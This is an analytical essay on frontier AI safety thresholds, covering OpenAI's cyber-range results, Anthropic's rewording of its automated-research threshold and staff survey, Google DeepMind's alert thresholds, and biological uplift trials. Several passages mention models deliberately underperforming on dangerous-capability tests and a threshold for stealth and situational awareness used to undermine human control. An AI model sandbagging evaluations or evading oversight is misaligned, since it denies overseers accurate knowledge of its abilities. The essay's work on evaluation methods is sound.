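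| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports the times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Excluding that run is reasonable if the fault was unrelated to the model's performance, and counting it as a failure would still give 11 successes out of 12.

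The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. The results are mainly relevant to the second route to Critical, which is carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish. The models formed and tested their own hypotheses and built or repaired tools as they went. The institute had not seen this on its earlier networks.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The error matters because a complete attack includes getting into the network. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failures suggest that the head start alone was not enough to succeed. Only repeating the test without the error would show how much it helped the Astra models.

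The institute also switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. This is appropriate for a capability test, but it means the results do not show how easily a member of the public could use Astra for an attack.

Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra would break into this network at least 74% of the time. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve runs had the same target.

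The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also helps judge OpenAI's earlier decision to rate that model High instead of Critical. If Sol had broken into Zero Energy regularly, the decision would have looked like a false clearance. Sol's failures fit the lower rating but do not prove it correct, because even if Sol made twelve attempts and failed them all, its true success rate could be as high as 26%.

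## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

OpenAI changed its tests but kept its definitions of High and Critical. Anthropic has changed its tests and has also repeatedly reworded its threshold for automated AI research, the point at which AI could take over or greatly speed up the work of building better AI. The worry is that each improved AI would then help build the next one faster, and other dangerous abilities would emerge before anyone had prepared for them.

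Clinical trial investigators also change their plans, and they record each change in a dated protocol amendment. A regulator can then compare the change with what the investigators knew at the time. Readers can use the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in much the same way.

### The amendments of 2024

Anthropic's first policy specified evaluations in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement for an affirmative case, an argument that a model is far enough below the thresholds. It reasoned that tests fixed in advance might miss new risks, or raise alarms when a model was still well short of being dangerous. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

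The same revision dropped the sixfold buffer that Anthropic had wanted between any model that passed and the danger level. Anthropic had measured this buffer in effective computing power, which counts better training methods as extra computing power. It concluded that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be, and asked for informal estimates instead. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

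Each reason is plausible, but a longer interval requires a larger buffer. Anthropic had retested after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or after three months, whichever came first. By its own informal estimate, improvements made after training were worth another threefold increase a year, or about 1.3-fold in three months and 1.7-fold in six. Combined with the fourfold increase, a model could therefore have gained up to about 5.3-fold just before a retest, which the sixfold buffer covered. On the new six-month schedule it could gain about 6.9-fold, and there is no longer a fixed buffer.

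Anthropic disclosed at the time that it had already departed from the old rules. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late, replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy, and used tests in one domain that were not designed to establish the buffer. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason before it answered. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and the first three probably did matter less than the weak elicitation. But the new policy relaxed or removed the rule that Anthropic had broken in each of those three cases. In a clinical trial, investigators would report such lapses as protocol deviations, and a later amendment would not make them compliant.

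### From an entry-level researcher to the whole research staff

Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in the October 2024 revision and has reworded it several times since.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Split the threshold in two: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating AI progress | To clarify which thresholds needed safeguards beyond its existing standard |
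| February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy; described acceleration as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | A company that paused alone could leave the least careful developers to set the pace |
| April 2026 | Specified that progress in AI capabilities must double, rather than researchers' productivity | Readers had pointed out that the wording was unclear |
| July 2026 | Excluded cases where AI speeds up research but overall progress is steady or slowing | Such a trend might simply continue, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration |

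Anthropic gave a reason for the February rewrite as a whole, but not for the new wording of this threshold. The 2026 revisions also removed the entry-level test. Under the July wording, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if it determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold met if it determines that there has been a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that is probably due to automated AI research.

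For the second, Anthropic must observe or expect "double the rate of progress". It compares the new rate with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest it has seen without much help from AI over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and better algorithms are worth another threefold increase, for a 9-fold gain in effective computing power. Because these gains compound, doubling the rate would require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. An 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times the old rate.

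The 9-fold figure is only an illustration, and the policy does not state the actual baseline. The 2025 version included a specific estimate that outsiders could dispute. Anthropic estimated that effective computing power had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so a doubled rate would be roughly 1,000-fold a year.

Suppose that progress without AI tools would have slowed from 9-fold a year to 3-fold, and that AI tools brought it back up to 9-fold. AI would have doubled the rate, since a 9-fold gain equals two successive 3-fold gains, but the observed pace would not change. Under the July change, Anthropic would not count this as a crossing. It argues that if AI keeps offsetting a slowdown from other causes, progress may carry on as before. But AI's contribution could keep growing after the slowdown ends, and the acceleration would then come quickly. Comparing progress with a world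 without AI would give an earlier warning, but nobody can observe that world. The July test gives a later warning because it relies on the pace of progress that Anthropic can observe.

The burden of proof also seems to have moved. The 2024 policy put it on whoever wanted to clear a model, but the new threshold is met only "if we determine" that one of the two conditions holds, which is closer to treating a model as safe until shown otherwise. Anthropic still recommends that the industry make strong arguments for safety once a model crosses the threshold, but those arguments come after the determination.

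Crossing the threshold also has different consequences now. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026) reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Its present commitments to delay depend partly on competitors. If Anthropic has a model past this threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If testing wrongly placed such a model below the threshold, it would not trigger this commitment.

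### Sixteen members of staff

By early 2026, most of Anthropic's automated tests of research skill had saturated. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, beat the best human performance on every task, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's safety document for the model. One task measured how much a model could speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation on a chip. Mythos Preview's best speedup was 399-fold, compared with 252-fold for Claude Opus 4.5 and 190-fold for the newer Opus 4.6. A model's best result depends partly on luck and on how many attempts it gets, so the tests did not rank models reliably even before saturating.

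For Opus 4.6, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined how the company used the survey to conclude that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five of the 16 initially chose an answer above the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

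METR's most serious criticism of the survey concerned its answer options, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had thought there was a 40% chance of replacement, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that it was unlikely, and Anthropic could have reported the result in the same words. METR considered the small sample only a minor problem, which seems right, because asking 200 people would have shown more precisely how many put the chance below 50%, but not whether they meant 1% or 40%.

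The survey's framing may also have led staff to understate what the model could do, according to METR. The opening described the survey as a main input for "ruling out or in" the next safety level. The table containing the key question was labelled as a list of capabilities that Anthropic did not expect to see within three months.

Anthropic contacted only employees whose answers suggested a higher risk. It said they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, a one-sided check biases the result. If misreading the question led some people to answer too high and others too low, Anthropic would have corrected only the high answers. It could have avoided this by contacting all 16 respondents, or a random selection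 of them.

One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted this as a "no". In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer. METR left the complaint out of a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. One answer would not have changed the conclusion, but the mistake made the group look unanimous when it was divided.

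METR also doubted that staff could judge the question well, because its own randomised trials had shown that it is hard to get reliable estimates from people of how AI affects their work. And it disagreed that risk is low just because AI cannot fully automate research, since progress could still accelerate enormously if AI ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

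METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any important field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Its agreement is therefore much less useful as support for Anthropic's procedure, since nobody has months of public experience with a model before deciding whether to release it.

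Anthropic used a staff survey again for Mythos Preview. *Autonomy Threat Models*, another outside summary of the same document, reports that one of 18 people thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The drop from five in 16 in the earlier survey more likely reflects differences in the questions or follow-up than a real decline in concern, since the models had become much more capable. METR recommends larger samples, neutral wording, and either an option such as "below 1%" or a blank space for any percentage, which would make such surveys easier to compare.

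### The capability index

Anthropic also tracks progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it found that the index was rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*. If the index measures progress evenly, a doubled rate of progress would be a ratio of 2, and most of that range is above 2. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model was below the threshold, because it attributed the faster rise to human research. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

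The decision therefore depends on judging how much of a doubling automation caused. Under the July wording, it need only be plausible that automation caused a substantial part. Important human discoveries do not rule this out, because the people who made them may have used AI throughout.

In July 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 below the threshold too. It judged the model comparable in research ability to Claude Mythos 5, released earlier that summer, and not close to being able to replace its researchers. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic introduced a more capable model, Model 2, that it planned to use only internally. In a passage quoted by Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements.

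The blogger thezvi (2026), discussing the August document in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the index, or about a month of normal progress. But thezvi suspects that this gap understates Model 2's capabilities, because Anthropic may have built it for internal research without the usual range of general skills. If so, a general index is a poor way to detect when a model crosses this threshold, since a company trying to automate its research would have good reason to build specialised models.

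### Do the CoBench scores differ by more than chance?

The August report's newer test, CoBench, requires a model to find the root causes of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, and estimated that a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%.

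The table shows how many problems it would take for each of these differences to exceed the usual 95% margin of error, if every attempt were independent.

| Comparison | Gap | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview above Mythos 5 | 4.5 points | about 940 |
| Model 2 above Mythos Preview | 8.0 points | about 290 |
| Model 2 above Mythos 5 | 12.5 points | about 120 |
| Model 2 below the 85% line | 22.2 points | about 20 |

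The models attempted the same problems, which makes comparisons between them more precise. If two models' per-problem results had a correlation of 0.5, the first three figures would fall by half. Even so, the drop from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 could easily be chance unless CoBench contains several hundred problems. Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had trained, so noise or something peculiar to the test is a more likely cause of the drop than a general loss of ability.

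The gap between Model 2 and the line would exceed sampling noise on almost any serious test, so noise is a poor reason to doubt the August determination. Noise matters more for forecasting when a model will reach the line. Two more rises as large as the one from Mythos 5 to Model 2 would take the score to 87.8%, but if that rise was partly luck, reaching the line will take longer.

The filtering causes a different problem, which adding tasks would not solve. Suppose two equally good models each solve 60 of 100 tasks, with 50 in common. If the testers remove the 60 that the first model solved, it scores zero on the remaining 40 and the second scores 25%. Removing the tasks that Mythos Preview solved easily puts it at a similar, though smaller, disadvantage against later models. This may account for part of Model 2's 8-point lead over Mythos Preview.

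Filtering also makes the 85% threshold harder to reach. If half the original problems were easy for Mythos Preview and Model 2 could solve all of those, Model 2 would score about 81% on the full set. Anthropic can reasonably set a threshold for the harder set, but it then has to keep that set fixed. If it removed the easy problems again after each new model, scores could stay below 85% indefinitely while the models kept improving.

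The 85% line is the least certain part. Anthropic's staff collectively solved every problem in the set, but a single researcher probably would not. Research also requires more than finding the cause of a known problem, including deciding what to work on and recognising when a result is wrong. A model could score above 85% and still be unable to replace the staff, or score lower and still speed up their work dramatically. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes more generally that existing benchmarks and other evidence are not enough to measure automated AI research.

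### Should a company honour a badly worded threshold?

Some of Anthropic's changes have a good defence, including the April clarification. It restored a meaning that Anthropic had written down long before it saw Mythos Preview, since the 2025 version had already defined acceleration by the growth of effective computing power. Mythos Preview's safety document distinguished a fourfold gain in productivity from a doubling of progress, on the grounds that extra research effort brings diminishing returns. The clarification looks suspicious because, if Anthropic's staff really had become four times as productive, the model would have crossed the threshold under the reading that the company rejected.

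A threshold can also turn out to be in the wrong place. In 2024 Anthropic decided that a model reaching its threshold for autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself and keep running on its own, did not need stronger safeguards, so it made the threshold a checkpoint that prompts more testing. Keeping expensive, unnecessary safeguards would have taken effort away from real dangers. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the February rewrite, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, though readers could easily think it had bound itself.

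The case for honouring the original wording is that a commitment matters most when the company no longer wants to keep it. thezvi argues that people rushing to release a model will find reasons why crossing a threshold should not count, and that some of those reasons will be persuasive. thezvi accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they would not dare to write strict ones, but wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event.

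Revising the threshold also weakens the evidence that a clearance provides. Suppose a company's tests detect 80% of crossings, but the company responds to a quarter of those detections by rewriting the threshold. It then acts on only 60% of crossings. Outsiders cannot estimate how often a company will do this, so they cannot tell how much protection they are getting.

Removing the entry-level test is the hardest change to defend on these grounds. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it published the rewritten policy. By August, according to thezvi, substantial numbers of its engineers were saying that models might replace junior employees within several months. Under the 2025 wording, this would have raised the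 question of whether a model had crossed the threshold, but the July wording compared models with Anthropic's whole research staff.

Anthropic gave up less protection than this suggests. Crossing the entry-level threshold would have required it to identify the main risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. It had already promised such reports for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. When a threshold becomes hard to assess, applying its requirements early is better than moving it, because nobody then has much to gain from how the threshold is worded.

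### Amending a threshold without seeing the results

Investigators can change even a trial's main outcome, as long as the people making the change do not know how it will affect the result. This happened in spring 2020 in a US government trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir. The investigators had planned to compare how ill patients were on day 15, but a fixed day seemed a poor choice as doctors elsewhere learned that Covid-19 could last longer than expected. Statisticians who did not know which patients had received the drug, and had seen no outcome data, proposed measuring the time to recovery instead. The investigators kept the original measure as the most important secondary outcome and reported that both measures favoured remdesivir.

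Investigators can sometimes also use the trial's own data, if they look only at the combined results for both groups. If fewer patients are dying than expected, the investigators can enrol more without learning which group is doing better, and this barely changes the false-positive rate.

A company that chooses a threshold's wording after seeing the separate results can pick whichever one clears its model. This gives it the same advantage as repeating a test until the model passes. If a model is exactly at the threshold under three wordings, and each is tested independently at a 5% error rate, the company would falsely clear it 14% of the time.

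Anthropic's recent amendments took effect close to the time of the decisions they affected. The April wording took effect five days before Anthropic published its safety document for Mythos Preview. The July wording took effect on 8 July, and the August report covered the company's models as of 15 July. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determinations and also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They therefore cannot show that they reworded the threshold without knowing the results, though this does not show that they did so to avoid a crossing.

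Staff cannot be blind to models they use every day, but many disputes about wording can be settled without knowing anything about a model. The July question was whether AI that merely offsets a slowdown should count as dramatic acceleration. Anthropic could have put this question to outside experts as a hypothetical case, using invented growth rates and not mentioning its current models. For a test such as CoBench, the experts could set the threshold and the rules for removing problems without seeing the scores, which someone else would hold.

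An amendment could also apply only to models whose training starts after its publication. That would stop a company from rewriting a threshold for a model it had already tested, though the company could still anticipate what the next model would do. An urgent change that tightened the rules could take effect at once, because it would not help the company clear a model.

The simplest protection is to report each determination under both the old and the new wording for a year or so, as the remdesivir investigators did with their two outcomes. In August 2026, Anthropic would then have stated both whether Model 2 could do the work of an entry-level researcher and whether it could replace the entire research staff. Anthropic could still have acted on the new threshold, and readers would have known whether the new wording changed the answer.

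## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and the delay in detecting a crossing

Anthropic gave up its fixed buffer in 2024, but Google DeepMind still builds one into its testing. In the first version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind (2024) promised "early warning evaluations", run often enough to give notice before a model reached a critical capability level, the company's term for a capability threshold. The buffer is the gap between this level and a lower alert threshold. A model that reaches the alert threshold gets closer study. The gap should be wide enough that if a model stays below the alert threshold, no successor will reach the critical level before the next test.

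### A quick screen and a closer look

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, requires a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, with an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Later versions go through these steps:

1. Compare the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size. Reassess it only if it is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk.
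2. Run the early warning evaluations and compare the results with the alert threshold for each critical level.
3. If the model reaches an alert threshold, have experts judge how close it is to the critical level, and write a response plan.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), if the experts cannot rule out that a model has reached the critical level, the company applies safeguards as though it had.

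Using two stages reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous models. Suppose the alert catches 95% of dangerous models and the experts recognise 90% of those. Together they catch 85.5%, fewer than either stage would alone. But if 16% of harmless models set off the alert and the experts wrongly judge a tenth of those to be dangerous, only 1.6% of harmless models cause a false alarm. The experts can correct an unneeded alert, but they never review a model that the alert missed, so the company should make the alert easy to set off.

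### The Gemini determinations

Google DeepMind placed all four models in the table below the critical levels for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

| Model | Cybersecurity alert | CBRN alert |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Reached | Reached; the company could not rule out the critical level at first, but later did |
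| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Reached | Not reached, under a revised framework |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Reached | Not reached |

Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had still not published a model card, its equivalent of a system card. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, records that Google DeepMind also placed the model below its critical levels for autonomy and instrumental reasoning (a model's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight).

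The Gemini 3 Pro report gives the most detail about the cybersecurity tests. The model solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google DeepMind's original set, which put it above the alert threshold. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. For the second stage, the company used 13 new challenges that each simulate a whole attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved none from start to finish, and the experts concluded that it was below the critical level. If the 13 challenges are a random sample of similar attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the share it could solve is 0 to 25%.

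Testers made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would solve a challenge 10% of the time with 10 attempts and 87% of the time with 200, so two models' scores are comparable only if both models had the same number of attempts.

For AI research, the company used five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, and ran each 24 times. To calculate 95% intervals, it repeatedly drew 16 of those runs at random and, for most tasks, took the best score in each draw. The interval therefore cannot extend above the best of the original 24 scores, even though a 25th run could score higher. This understates the uncertainty about how high a model can score, which matters most because an alert is supposed to catch what a model can do at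 its best.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports an average RE-Bench score of 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. A score of 1 matches a human expert's solution. The card also reports that the model's cybersecurity skills had improved but that it was still below the critical level in extra testing. It does not give the number of runs or confidence intervals for these results, and it refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more on the evaluations.

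### Tracked levels and Gemini 4

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added tracked capability levels, which cover "significant" harm, while critical levels cover "severe" harm. A tracked level is a capability threshold with its own risk assessment and safeguards, whereas an alert threshold only warns that a critical level may be near. The company has set two tracked levels so far, one for CBRN weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness, the skills a model would need to undermine human control.

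In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI welcomes the earlier protection but criticises the definitions. The tracked and critical levels for CBRN differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and the framework does not explain the difference in practice, so two careful assessors could reach opposite conclusions from the same results. The framework also defines alert thresholds for critical levels but not for tracked ones, so no lower threshold warns that a model is nearing a tracked level. It sets no tracked level for cybersecurity, where the alert had stayed on since Gemini 2.5 Pro.

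Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against both kinds of level for CBRN weapons and loss of control, and against critical levels for cybersecurity and manipulation. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some parts of the work. It also considers whether the model recognised CBRN tests and deliberately underperformed.

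*Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Argon's successor on 28 October, 15 days after the date on Argon's model card, and described it as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Google offered Carbon first to cyber defenders, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list, whose newest entry is dated 5 November, includes Argon but not Carbon. A limited release may justify a lighter assessment, but a buffer based on Argon's results would also have to cover any capability Carbon gained over Argon.

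### How far below the threshold should an alert be?

The Gemini 3.1 Pro card says that if a model is below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. This assumption holds only if the buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level covers both the growth in ability before the next test and the error in the current test.

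Write *T* for the test score that corresponds to the critical level, *g* for the expected growth before the next test, *σ* for the standard error of the score and *τ* for the standard deviation of the growth. If measurement error and growth are independent and roughly follow bell curves, the alert threshold should be at

*A* = *T* − *g* − *z* · √(*σ*² + *τ*²)

where *z* is 1.645 for a 5% chance of giving no alert at the last test before a crossing. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 60, the standard error is 4 points, and models gain 8 points on average between tests, with a standard deviation of 3. The square root is then 5, and the alert should be at 60 − 8 − 8.2, or about 44. Roughly half of the 16-point margin covers growth and half covers uncertainty.

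The next table shows the results for other margins. A crossing is missed if the test gives no alert even though ability will just reach 60 by the next test. The results for unneeded alerts are for a model with a true score of 40, whose successor would typically reach only 48.

| Alert threshold | Margin | Missed crossings | Unneeded alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 8 points | 50% | 0.1% |
| 48 | 12 points | 21% | 2% |
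| 44 | 16 points | 5% | 16% |
| 40 | 20 points | 0.8% | 50% |
| 36 | 24 points | 0.07% | 84% |

A company that allowed only for average growth would set the alert at 52 and miss half of all crossings. Widening the margin from 16 to 20 points would prevent most of the remaining misses but triple the unneeded alerts. That is probably worth it if an alert takes a few weeks of expert time, and less so if it delays every release.

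Using four times as many tasks would halve the standard error and reduce the margin to about 14 points. Testing twice as often would reduce it to about 11 if growth is steady, because each model would have less time to improve before the next test. But the April framework's narrower conditions for reassessing later versions may lengthen the gap between assessments, which would require a wider margin.

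Neither change corrects for scores that are consistently too low because of weak elicitation or sandbagging, so the margin has to include a separate allowance for that shortfall. If tests understate every model's capability by 5 points and the alert stays at 44, the chance of missing a crossing rises from 5% to 27%.

The original cybersecurity challenges leave little room for such a margin. With 12 challenges, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 14 points, and the score rose by 42 points between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A margin that covers another rise of that size plus the measurement error would be about 65 points. Even if the critical level corresponded to a perfect score, the alert threshold would have to be about 4 of the 12 challenges.

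### How weak tests delay detection

Calculating the margin this way assumes that the test works equally well at every level of ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model the case where it does not. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale from 0 to 10 and assume that each test is designed to detect a particular level of danger and never detects a level the model has not reached. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high.

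The detection rate, *r*, describes how well the tests cover each part of the scale. Once a model has passed the danger threshold, *y*\*, and reached level *y*, the chance that no test has revealed the crossing is

exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), integrated from *y*\* to *y*

With a constant rate *r*, the chance of still missing the crossing is *e* raised to the power of −*r* times the distance past the threshold. It therefore shrinks as models move further beyond the threshold, but only if there are tests for those higher levels.

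Bova and colleagues set the threshold at 5 and let danger rise by one level per time step. They compare a strong set of tests with a weak one that has a quarter of its detection rate. Their results are consistent with detection rates of 2 and 0.5 per level. The detection lag is the average delay between crossing the threshold and detecting the crossing, counting only crossings that the tests eventually detect.

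| Scenario | Strong tests: chance of missing the crossing | Strong tests: lag | Weak tests: chance of missing the crossing | Weak tests: lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same detection rate at every level | Below 0.01% | 0.5 steps | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| Rate falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | Just under 0.5 steps | 41% | 1.27 steps |

In the first scenario, even the weak tests usually detect the crossing, because each advance is another chance to detect it. In the second, evaluators have hardly any tests for abilities above level 6. The weak tests work normally only from level 5 to level 6, and their chance of missing the crossing rises from just under 10% to 40%. If the threshold is beyond the point where testing drops off, both sets of tests miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

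The average lag for the weak tests falls from 1.5 to 1.27 steps even though the testing has got worse, because many crossings that would have been found late are now never found and don't count towards the average. A company that measured only how quickly it had found past crossings could wrongly conclude that its testing had improved. If a company released a model at every step, a lag of 1.5 steps would mean one or two false clearances.

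In another scenario, Bova and colleagues put nearly all the testing above level 6. This adds about one step to the lag, and evaluators see little sign of rising danger before the threshold. The researchers recommend splitting the budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers. Google DeepMind did something similar when it prepared the 13 harder challenges because it expected the original set to become inadequate.

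These percentages are not estimates for any company. Bova and colleagues chose the rates for illustration and acknowledge that such rates are difficult to infer from real evaluations. Their model has no false positives, so it also cannot show when an alert threshold is too low. Its assumption that a test will keep missing an ability it has missed once is more realistic.

### When the alert never turns off

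In the worked example, models gain 8 points between tests and the alert is 16 points below the critical level, so the alert should come on about two tests before a crossing. Google DeepMind's cybersecurity alert was on for four assessed models in a row. The alerts alone do not show whether the alert threshold was too low, progress towards the critical level was slower than the company expected, or one of the models crossed the critical level and the second stage missed it.

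Once an alert is certain to come on, it no longer changes *q*, the probability that a model is at or above the threshold. If *q* was 10% before the test, it is still 10% afterwards. The determination then depends entirely on the second stage, and the company has lost its advance notice. Pressure to release can weaken that stage too. Bova and colleagues warn that evaluators facing a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then focus on justifying the dismissal.

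The framework's main response is safeguards. Google DeepMind kept its cybersecurity safeguards on for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. This reduces the harm from a false clearance but does not remove it, because a model that reaches a critical level also needs a safety case for the remaining risk. The framework also allows more frequent testing if progress is fast enough to use up the buffer.

If a model remains far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the company may instead update the alert threshold. This can make the alert informative again, but it is safe only if new evidence shows that the old margin was wider than necessary. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 44 to 52 because the alert kept triggering would increase missed crossings from 5% to 50%.

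The CBRN alert shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such a change. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold, but Gemini 3 Pro did not, after Google DeepMind revised its framework to focus more directly on expected harm in the world. The alert turned off because the company changed its method, and there is no sign that the models had become less capable. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, and showed no significant change on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The new alert threshold may well be the better one, since benchmark scores are a poor proxy for harm. Even so, Google DeepMind sensibly kept the safeguards on.

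For cybersecurity, the company could base a new alert on the harder challenges. Waiting for the first complete solution would give little notice, because a model able to solve 20% of such challenges would still fail all 13 about 5% of the time. If the next generation improved as much as Gemini 3 Pro did on the old set, it could solve around 60%. Each challenge has several stages, such as exploring a network and exploiting a flaw, so an alert based on the number of stages completed could trigger before a model had carried out a complete attack.

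## Trials of human uplift for biological threats

Benchmark scores are a poor proxy for harm partly because benchmarks test the model alone, whereas an attack needs people who can use its answers. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with ordinary resources. Researchers measure it in trials that use a safe stand-in for the real task. These trials are the capability tests most like clinical trials, but few companies had run them by mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic.

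### Anthropic's planning trial

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet access. Other participants could also use Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 with the safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

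The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11% and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. All participants made critical errors. Anthropic divided each model group's average by the control group's to get uplift ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk.

Both ratios were below 2.8. Anthropic decided that Sonnet 4 was below its threshold, but it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed it because the model was too close. Its policy then required stronger safeguards unless it could show that a model was below the threshold, so it applied them to Opus 4. Anthropic said at the time that it had not determined whether the model needed them.

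No model could have reached the upper cut-off on this test. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so with a control average of 25% the highest possible ratio was 4. Anthropic's alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points, because the largest possible gain over the control average was 75 points.

### How uncertain is a ratio of 2.53?

Anthropic gave no interval for the ratio, but a reader can estimate one with a method devised by the statistician Edgar Fieller. Call the model group's average *A* and the control group's *C*, with standard errors *s*ₐ and *s*꜀. A ratio *r* is consistent with the data if

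|*A* − *r* · *C*| ≤ *t* · √(*s*ₐ² + *r*² · *s*꜀²)

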